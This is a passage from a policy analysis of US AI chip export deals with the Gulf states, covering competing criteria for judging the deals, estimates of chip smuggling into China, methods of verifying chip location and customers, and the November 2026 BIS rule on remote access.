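Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred to see chips spread among several competing companies. A government could still seize the data centres and combine them to train one huge model, but this would be difficult. For security, they wanted large buyers to cut ownership ties with China and Russia and remove equipment from companies such as Huawei. They also wanted buyers to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on protecting AI systems, report where the chips are, and get American permission before passing them on. They wanted to prevent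 Chinese customers from training advanced models on the chips remotely, but opposed a complete ban on Chinese use because they saw an advantage in keeping those customers dependent on foreign cloud services.

Under one proposal, the most important concession to seek from the Gulf is an end to its investment in China's AI and semiconductor industries. Promises of investment in America count for little, since they often include projects already under way. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes a similar case and adds that Gulf money could pay for American cloud infrastructure in poorer countries, where China currently outspends the United States.

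The July 2026 rule looks poor by this last indicator. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. However, Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. BIS rewarded the UAE for past cooperation, and such a reward does not require the UAE to do anything further.

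### The case for the deals

The fullest defence came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) claimed in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the United States would benefit from capital, closer ties between the Gulf and American technology, and electricity.

They argue that the big cloud companies used to pay for their own data centres but now need outside investors for the largest ones. More than 150 smaller companies that rent out AI chips have weaker credit, and a single rise in interest rates can end one of their projects. Gulf investors can supply cheaper money to both groups. Mowshowitz doubted that the biggest companies were short of funds, given how cheaply they can borrow, and asked how much of the promised trillion dollars was real. Both could be right, since the small firms may need Gulf money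 even if Microsoft doesn't, but then the benefit is smaller than that sum suggests.

Patel and colleagues expected the Gulf states to come to rely on American hardware and software if Washington enforced tight security. Mowshowitz answered that a customer can switch to a different AI model by changing a few lines of code. This is less true of chips, because moving a large data centre to another maker's chips means replacing its most expensive equipment and rewriting much of its software.

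He agreed that electricity was a real benefit. Patel and colleagues argued that American grids were reaching their limits and that Europe, which could have helped, had its own shortages and slow permits. They concluded that the deals would give American companies more computing power, because those companies would run or rent most of the Gulf capacity.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, proposed a much simpler test. He wrote that the only question was whether China wished it had made these deals, and he thought the answer was obviously yes. He repeated the point in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, and also said the deals contained extensive security requirements.

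Sacks's test is too easy to pass. China would presumably have liked to win the Gulf as a customer whatever the United States charged and whatever security terms it obtained, so a careless deal would pass as easily as a well-negotiated one. A rival's interest shows that a partnership has some value, but the United States also needs to know what it gave up in return. Mowshowitz also questioned whether China could have made a comparable deal, since it had no similar quantity of chips to sell.

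### The goals behind the tests

These writers disagree partly about facts, such as how much generating capacity the United States can build, and partly about what the country should be trying to achieve. Some months before the Gulf deals, Winter-Levy (2024) described three competing strategies in *The AI Export Dilemma*, which drew on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics.

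Supporters of "control" would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of close allies. They tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs within a few years, and think even a short lead could be decisive. They worry about Chinese theft. They also worry that a host state might seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, or join the AI race itself and leave everyone less time for safety work.

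Supporters of "diffusion" would sell American technology as widely and quickly as possible. They often expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and think customers who start with one country's technology will be slow to switch. Supporters of "leverage" would sell chips country by country in exchange for concessions. Their approach requires a good estimate of American bargaining power, because Washington will lose the partner if it demands too much and forgo concessions if it demands too little.

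The control strategy contains two separate goals, denying computing power to China and keeping frontier development at home, which makes four in all.

| Goal | Belief that supports it | Tests that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China computing power | China is short of advanced chips and would use more of them for military purposes | Mowshowitz's security condition; the security indicator of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
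| Keep frontier development at home | AI may soon transform the balance of power | Mowshowitz's counterfactual condition; the Carnegie chip thresholds |
| Win market share | AI will spread gradually, and early suppliers will keep their customers | Sacks's question; the argument of Patel and colleagues about technology ties |
| Gain diplomatic leverage | The American advantage in chips is large now but may not last | Mowshowitz's best-deal condition; the Carnegie concessions indicator |

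These tests can give different results for the same deal, even when all the facts about the chips are known. Suppose G42 buys 200,000 chips, guards them perfectly, and uses them to train one of the world's best models. The deal succeeds at keeping the chips from China. It also succeeds as a sale, so Sacks could fairly call it a win. But it creates a leading AI developer outside the United States, which the Carnegie thresholds are meant to prevent. Whether the deal worked as leverage depends on what the UAE gave in return.

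The US government has not chosen a single goal. Sacks stressed market share, and in March 2026 he called the sales to the UAE a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a commitment to the global adoption of American technology and, in the same sentence, to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. These two aims are compatible for most customers but conflict when a buyer is commercially attractive and only partly trusted, as in the Gulf.

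### Must every condition hold?

"If and only if all" is a strong claim. It means a deal that fails any one condition is bad, however well it does on the others, and a deal that meets them all is good.

The claim makes most sense if one considers harms and benefits separately. Robust security and a reliable partner limit the harm a deal can do, but they don't by themselves give the exporter anything new. In Mowshowitz's three-condition version, the benefit comes from the counterfactual condition, because the deal uses chips that would otherwise have sat idle. If the chips would have run in Texas anyway, moving them to a secure building in a friendly country gains the exporter nothing. The argument fails if a deal brings some other benefit. If the UAE agreed to stop funding Chinese chipmakers, for example, that might be worth losing some computing power at home, especially to someone whose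 goal is leverage.

The conditions also don't account for the size of a deal. American buyers might well have bought the 18,000 chips in Humain's first order, in which case the order fails the counterfactual condition. But losing that many chips does little harm, and a modest diplomatic gain could outweigh it. The standard should be much stricter for a shipment of a million chips.

Strong security can partly make up for weak trust. Mowshowitz did not trust the Gulf states, but thought that a sufficiently strict arrangement could make trust unnecessary. He also insisted that the partners must remain friends. These positions are hard but not impossible to reconcile, since even perfect monitoring would not stop a hostile host from cutting the power.

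Trust in a partner is a poor substitute for security. Sacks said in Riyadh that there was no risk of the technology reaching the wrong hands through a friend like Saudi Arabia. In reply, the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* points out that leaks can be unintentional, because advanced AI in the Gulf will attract foreign spies whatever its hosts want. A model can still be stolen from a loyal partner with weak defences. The case is different for a close ally with strong defences, such as South Korea. Its buyers will run their Nvidia chips without American functional control, so the purchase fails a literal reading of Mowshowitz's test, yet few analysts object to it.

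It therefore seems better to treat basic security as a minimum that every deal must meet, and to weigh the other considerations against each other. Investment cannot recover stolen model weights, but gains elsewhere can make up for a disappointing price or a somewhat unreliable partner. The minimum should depend on the number of chips and what will run on them. It may also differ between projects in one country, because *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the Gulf partnerships vary considerably in how much operational control the American side has.

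American law already contains a test built this way, although it applies to sales to China. Under the January 2026 rule from BIS, a company that wants to sell chips of roughly the H200's class there must certify, among other things, that the export will not delay any American order, that making the chips will not take up factory capacity needed for American customers, and that the buyer will screen its remote users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that American customers have received. BIS presumes that it should refuse applications without the certifications, and it still decides case by case on those that have them.

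Companies that sell to approved buyers in the UAE face no comparable requirement to show that American customers will not go short.

### Two meanings of "without the deal"

The counterfactual condition can refer to what the exporter would have done with the chips or to what the buyer could have obtained elsewhere, which negotiators call its outside option. If American companies would have run the chips at home, the export displaces domestic computing. Without the deal, the UAE might have bought Chinese chips, rented computing power abroad, or gone without.

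The answers are independent of each other, and the value of the deal depends on both:

| | The partner would have bought Chinese chips | The partner would have had no comparable chips |
|---|---|---|
| American companies would have run the chips at home | The United States gives up computing power at home and keeps a customer from China | Computing power moves from the United States to a partner that would not have had it |
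| The chips would have stood idle, or nobody would have made them | The United States gives up no computing power and keeps a customer from China | The United States gives up no computing power, but helps to create a new AI power |

Whether a buyer could get chips elsewhere and whether America could spare them are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. Sacks defended the sales by saying that refusal would "push them into the arms of China", as PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reports. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that America could spare the chips. The SemiAnalysis argument about overloaded grids explains why chips might stand idle in America, but it doesn't show that the Gulf had another supplier. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its AI chips outside China at the time, though they wanted America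 to win the region before that changed.

Schneider predicted that the deals would "cannibalize" American construction, and he thought that without them the Gulf would get no chips at all. Together, these two claims put the deals in the top right-hand cell, the least favourable of the four. The evidence for each claim has to be judged separately.

Whether a Chinese sale hurts the exporter also depends on the exporter's goal. A Huawei data centre in Riyadh is a loss if the goal is market share. But Mowshowitz pointed out that China was short of advanced chips, so each one it shipped to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. The sale could therefore be welcome if the main goal is to limit China's computing power.

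It is also unclear what counts as displacement. Most of the planned Emirati capacity was for American companies, so a chip that moves from Texas to Abu Dhabi may still serve the same American owner. Patel and colleagues count such a chip as available to the United States, but anyone whose goal is to keep frontier development on American soil would count it as lost.

Finally, the answer depends on which other policies one takes as given. Cowen treated local opposition to American data centres as a fixed obstacle. Mowshowitz called the electricity shortage a policy choice and thought the government could end it, so he regarded the deals as second best at most. The deals could also prolong the shortage. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, companies that can build in the Gulf will press less for faster permits and more power at home. One remedy it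 suggests is to release later batches of chips only as construction in the United States keeps pace.

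## Can the exporter verify where the chips are?

Mowshowitz's first condition is robust security, and the most basic part is knowing that the chips are still in the building they were sold for. Inspectors can check this fairly cheaply at a large, known data centre if they have a list of the chips and can get inside. The United States often has no such list, and BIS has few inspectors.

A location term needs four things before anyone can verify it:

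- a record of which chips went to the site, by serial number
- a way to check that they are still there
- an inspector, independent of the operator, with a right of entry
- a penalty if chips are missing.

Chip lists, inspections and penalties depend on each other. An inspector without a list can count the chips in a building but cannot tell how many should be there, and an operator who faces no penalty has little reason to care about the result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls rest on the assumption that the exporter can detect diversion after the sale, but provide no way to detect it. Even a perfect location check does not address remote access to the chips.

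### How many chips have gone astray

The most useful estimate of smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It put the amount smuggled in by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That is more than seven times what Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025. It is just under a quarter of all the computing power available to China, if the total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates.

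Other estimates are of a similar order but harder to compare. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached the country. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of a single chip. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centres, the number of chips would be roughly half that.

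Documented cases account for far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments in commercial records, worth about $13.4 million. That total is a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes.

The Texan company Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had used falsified shipping records to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the operation.

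Two cases still before the courts involve more money. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of at least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025. (The $2.5 billion often quoted for this case is the intermediary company's total purchases, according to Diario TI.) In October 2026 the owner of Earthmade Computer was arrested over another $300 million. Together with Hao Global, that makes nearly $1 billion, or perhaps 30,000 chips at $30,000 each. Most of the smuggling in Epoch's estimate is therefore not covered by these cases, and the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how much goes undetected.

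The chips in these cases moved through resellers and shell companies, mostly in South-East Asia, and none went through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Many may never have been installed at the declared address. A named campus with a known owner is much easier to check. The Gulf deals could therefore have a better record than the global figures suggest, but only if somebody tracks the chips until they reach the campus.

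### Records and reports from the operator

BIS learns the quantity and the buyer from licence applications and export filings. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), these records add up past shipments but do not show which chips are on site today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though the now-abolished validated-buyer programme required both logs and twice-yearly reports. The gap may be wider for the UAE, because approved buyers no longer file licence applications and chips shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi ordinarily generate no American export filing.

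Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. An auditor could then pick chips at random and follow the paperwork for each from the manufacturer to the data centre. They rate such document checks as weak by themselves, since people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. The checks are mainly useful for giving inspectors records to compare with what they find.

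Operators can also report automatically. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. Recent generations of chips also prove their identity cryptographically. The operator can show the results to BIS during an audit. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

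The software monitors a little over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch has counted worldwide. Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse. Core42, which rents out computing power, seems to fall under the requirement, while Microsoft's sites in Abu Dhabi seem not to. Leaving the seller to police its own customers also creates a conflict of interest.

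### Inspecting a sample

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks, and the inspector compares them with the export records. The inspector then chooses chips at random from the list of those shipped, finds them, reads their serial numbers and photographs them. Sampling from the racks instead would not reveal missing chips.

Nobody has to check every chip. If a share *d* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

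1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1 per cent of G42's 35,000 authorised chips, or 350, had disappeared. A random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. At five minutes a chip, the check would take one person 25 hours.

| Share missing | Missing from 35,000 chips | Chance of discovery, 60 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
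| 5% | 1,750 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 350 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 6% | 26% | 95% |

The chance of detecting a loss depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A huge campus therefore needs about the same sample as a small site, but more chips can go missing there unnoticed. In a fleet of 500,000, the same 350 missing chips are only 0.07 per cent, and a check of 300 would find the loss about one time in five. The formula assumes that chips disappear one by one. If whole servers go, an inspector learns little more from checking eight chips in the same server than from checking one, so inspectors should spread the sample across servers.

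The calculation also holds only if the inspector can recognise a genuine chip. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to mislead inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to verify the identity of the staff who show them round. A stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity cryptographically, though this takes longer. Even a thorough inspection shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

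Video can replace some visits. An auditor watches a live feed and directs the operator's staff to particular racks. This costs less than a visit but gives less certainty, especially now that AI can generate convincing video.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick a few serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. The burden on the data centre should be small, because operators replace broken chips anyway. In one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a counterfeit.

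### Could an auditor just count the racks?

David Sacks thought verification would be much simpler than this. In May 2025 he answered concerns about diversion by pointing out that a modern AI supercomputer is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so nobody can smuggle it like diamonds in a briefcase. He said an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks".

Mowshowitz replied, in the essay that ChinaTalk republished, that the valuable part is the chip inside the rack. He quoted an answer from o3, an OpenAI model, to the effect that a piece of hand luggage could hold more than $1 million worth of H100s and that an auditor who sees the enclosure cannot tell what is in it. He also thought that remote access was the larger danger, which Sacks's method does not address at all. (The same model guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent of the chips in a G42 data centre would leak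 under such a regime, but no data supports that range.)

Sacks has a point about large diversions. Nvidia's biggest GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 35,000 chips fill about 490 racks, and an auditor would notice if a hundred were gone. Avellar and Grunewald agree that a visit can be useful even without serial numbers, when a building is plainly too small for the chips it is supposed to contain. But weight is not much protection, since the defendants in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases allegedly shipped complete servers as freight. If the allegation about replicas is true, a count would have found the right number of machines while the real ones were in China. Counting racks is a reasonable first step, but it cannot replace checking the chips.

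### Timing a signal

An exporter can check a chip's location without a visit by measuring signal delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark server measures how long this took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

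Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets its reply after 3 milliseconds, the signal has had time to travel at most 600 kilometres there and back, so

maximum distance = ½ × 3 ms × 200 km/ms = 300 km.

The nearest point in China is about 2,400 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China. But the Iranian coast is less than 250 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the chip could still be in Iran, another embargoed state. To rule out Iran, the reply would have to reach the landmark within about 2 milliseconds, or other landmarks would have to narrow down the area.

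A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A slow or missing reply is a reason to send an inspector. The method also cannot locate chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off, which matters because so much smuggling happens before installation.

Location verification is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as the main security problem and expect chips to need better protection against tampering. The landmark servers and the network must also be trustworthy, since a capable adversary could distort the measurement. To address such worries, Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than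 hardware that nobody can tamper with.

Engineers have already built a simple version of location verification for the H100, and Fleet Intelligence uses communication delay as one of its signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

### What could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce in about a year with existing technology or legal powers. They rated how hard each method would be to evade, including for state-backed organisations.

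| Method | Who would carry it out | Cost or burden | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Much of the review could be automated | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | Labour-intensive; best kept for high-risk exports | High |
| Live video inspection | BIS or auditor | Cheaper than a visit | Medium |
| Random return of chips | BIS or auditor selects; operator ships | Registry, secure storage and trained staff | High |
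| Signal delay | Chip maker builds it; exporter or operator runs checks at BIS's request | Under $1 million for firmware; $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmark servers | High |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not the result of tests. "High" seems generous for signal delay, given the weaknesses they describe. But the method is cheap. At $30,000 a chip, even the upper estimate of the landmark servers' annual cost equals the price of about 400 chips, and the network could monitor millions. They recommend running signal-delay checks continuously, using video for periodic checks, and sending people when something looks wrong.

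The auditors in the table would be private firms accredited by BIS, and no accreditation system exists yet.

Checks at declared sites also need good records from further up the supply chain. In the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors could similarly miss a shipment that never reaches a declared data centre. Such a shipment is hard to find afterwards, because satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Recording each chip as it leaves the factory is far easier, because so few factories make them.

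### Inspectors and penalties

BIS has very few people to do this work. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official there, told ChinaTalk in 2022 that two people carried out its inspections in all of China, while about 30 Chinese companies were waiting for a check. Schneider concluded in 2025 that BIS had no serious capacity to inspect data centres. Recent staff numbers are hard to find. The export control officer stationed in the UAE also has to cover every other sensitive product.

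The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the gap. One officer could still check a sample of 300 chips at a single campus every few months. The shortage of officers matters more when chips are spread across hundreds of sites and resellers, which is a reason to concentrate exports in a few large data centres.

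American inspectors also need the host government's agreement to enter a building in another country. Wolf said that inspections in China depended on Beijing's permission. The published terms of the Gulf deals do not specify whether inspectors may arrive unannounced or choose which chips to see.

BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but criminal cases need the Justice Department and often an extradition. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling and passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers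 had contacted them. Megaspeed went on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year later and only after a public scandal. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law, and the final text had not been published.

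The bill is less strict than its supporters sometimes suggest. Senator Warren said any chip leaving the United States should be tagged. But according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, accepted some existing security practices as sufficient, and let the Commerce Secretary grant waivers. Eastland describes the later version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If inventory monitoring means only that operators report their own stock, it adds little without inspectors to check the reports.

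A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This could help where inspections are weakest, since a reseller's employee may know about a diversion long before officials do.

The Chip Security Act is attractive for compute deals mainly because it would cover advanced chips sent abroad whether or not the buyer needs a licence. That would include chips sent to G42, Microsoft's sites in Abu Dhabi and most buyers in South Korea and Norway.

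## Can it control who uses the chips and protect the models on them?

Customers use rented chips over a network, so checking where the chips are does not reveal who is using them. An inspector can find every chip in place in Abu Dhabi while a company in Shanghai is using all of them. To keep functional control, the exporter also has to limit who may rent the chips, and if American models run on them, somebody has to protect those models from theft. Since November 2026, US rules have restricted large rentals by Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

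### How a rival can use chips that never move

Suppose a Chinese developer opens an account with a cloud company in Malaysia, uploads its data and software, trains a model on several thousand chips, and downloads the finished weights. No chip has crossed a border, and the developer keeps the model even if the cloud company closes its account the next day.

The developer can rent the chips without signing the contract in its own name. A subsidiary in Singapore can sign instead, or a reseller that has bought capacity in bulk can sell some of it to the developer. The cloud company may then see only a Singaporean customer with an ordinary bank account.

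A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy chips and build a data centre abroad. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but exporters became unsure whether the requirement still applied after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. By then the best American chips may have been going to Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). In its guidance, BIS (2026) also said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could, until further notice, keep using the chips they had.

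### Checking the customer

The exporter usually knows which data centre is buying the chips, but only the data centre's operator knows who rents them, so any check on remote users depends on information from the operator. Avellar and Grunewald describe several checks that suit chip sellers and, with some changes, cloud companies.

Sellers already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald would have them also collect the names of the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and directors, the owners' shareholdings, the location of the computers and their intended use. The seller would compare the names with US lists of restricted companies and people, often using commercial software that traces ownership through corporate filings. The software can only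 find owners who appear in its data, so a careful buyer can hide behind a chain of companies in countries that keep company registers closed to the public.

An independent auditor can then check whether the seller did this properly. BIS already forbids "self-blinding", in which a company avoids learning about its customers, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

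An auditor can also compare a customer's stated business with the amount of computing power it uses. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should attract attention, but a front company that claims to develop AI would not, because its stated business would explain the heavy use.

To enforce a limit per customer, somebody has to measure how much computing each customer received. The cloud company takes its allocation logs, billing records and usage data and calculates

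computing done = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieved. An operator that cannot measure utilisation can assume a typical value or estimate it from the power the chips drew. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report the totals twice a year. A customer could still stay under the limit at each cloud company by splitting its work among several, so the companies would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

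| Check | Main weakness | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced identity and ownership checks | Hidden owners; the check happens before the sale and does not monitor later changes | Medium |
| Independent audit of those checks | Sellers may fail to report the customers who should trigger an audit | Medium |
| Comparing stated business with use | Front companies with a plausible business | Low |
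| Audit of computing supplied | Customers who split their work among several cloud companies | Medium |

None of these checks would do much to stop uses that need little computing power. Avellar and Grunewald warn that these may include some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development.

### What an operator can see of a customer's work

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented, for how long, and who pays. It can usually also measure how busy the chips are, how much electricity they draw, and how much data goes in and out. A large training job tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from a public chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it. The company can often guess from these patterns whether a customer is training a model or running a chatbot.

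It is much harder for the operator to see what customers do with the chips. Many large customers rent whole servers and install their own software, so the operator can't ordinarily see the data or the model. Nvidia's H100 and later chips also offer confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the operator's administrators can't read it. An operator in this position could not tell whether a customer was training a model to write advertisements or to select military targets. It can see more if it hosts the model itself, because customers' questions then pass through its software.

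Operators could monitor customers more intrusively, but hospitals, banks and competing AI developers rent chips partly because the operator doesn't look at their data. This is presumably why rules on remote access focus on who the customer is and how much it rents.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Holland & Knight explain that BIS counts separate sites together if a network connects them so that they work as a single pool.

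The word "for" extends the rule to intermediaries. It covers a customer from another country that trains "super intelligence" models (the rule's term for AI) on behalf of a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides them to such a company.

Before shipping, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The supplier therefore has a strong reason to insist on the information, and the data centre's operator has a reason to comply as long as it wants more chips.

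The rule also covers chips already in place. If an operator later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", and the operator needs permission even though the chips stay in their racks. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who were already above the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

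The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, if the supplier reports the details to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use the exemption, because the explanatory text at the front of the rule seems to require a licence after 90 days anyway.

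BIS also claimed that an older control already covered some rentals. Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads these words to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, and says they always meant this. National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive ban. The published regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider that operates abroad, so companies could reasonably have thought it applied to buyers of chips and not to those who rented them.

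| What the Chinese company does abroad | Does the chip supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Buys chips through a foreign subsidiary | Yes, since 2023; BIS normally refuses |
| Rents more than half of a data centre's computing power | Yes; according to BIS, since 2023 |
| Rents half or less, but more than 12 million TPP | Yes, since November 2026; BIS decides case by case |
| Rents half or less, and no more than 12 million TPP | Not because of the rental, though the country or the buyer may require one |

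The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies no matter who rents the chips, and it lets BIS attach conditions on customers before the chips arrive. American-owned recipients in these countries are exempt but must still observe the limit on Chinese rentals. BIS can add more countries to the list. Malaysia has also announced that it will require data centres to report their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

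The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale point out that it appears to regulate a service provided by foreign companies, although BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over such services. This suggests that it once thought it needed that power. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. In *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Gibson Dunn similarly thought that even the January rule on chip sales to China, which required sellers to consider the buyers' remote users, came close to the limit of BIS's mandate.

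### From 12 million TPP to 750 H100s

An H100 performs about 990 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s,

which agrees with the TechCrunch estimate of about 750. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, about 300 GB200s reach the same limit. They would fill little more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. With 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, the whole allowance needs about 1 megawatt, or a thousandth of the power planned for Stargate UAE.

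The formula for computing supplied shows what a customer could do with this amount. If 750 H100s run for a year (31.5 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million × 750 ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A customer at the threshold would need more than ten years to train such a model, but it could still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for many users.

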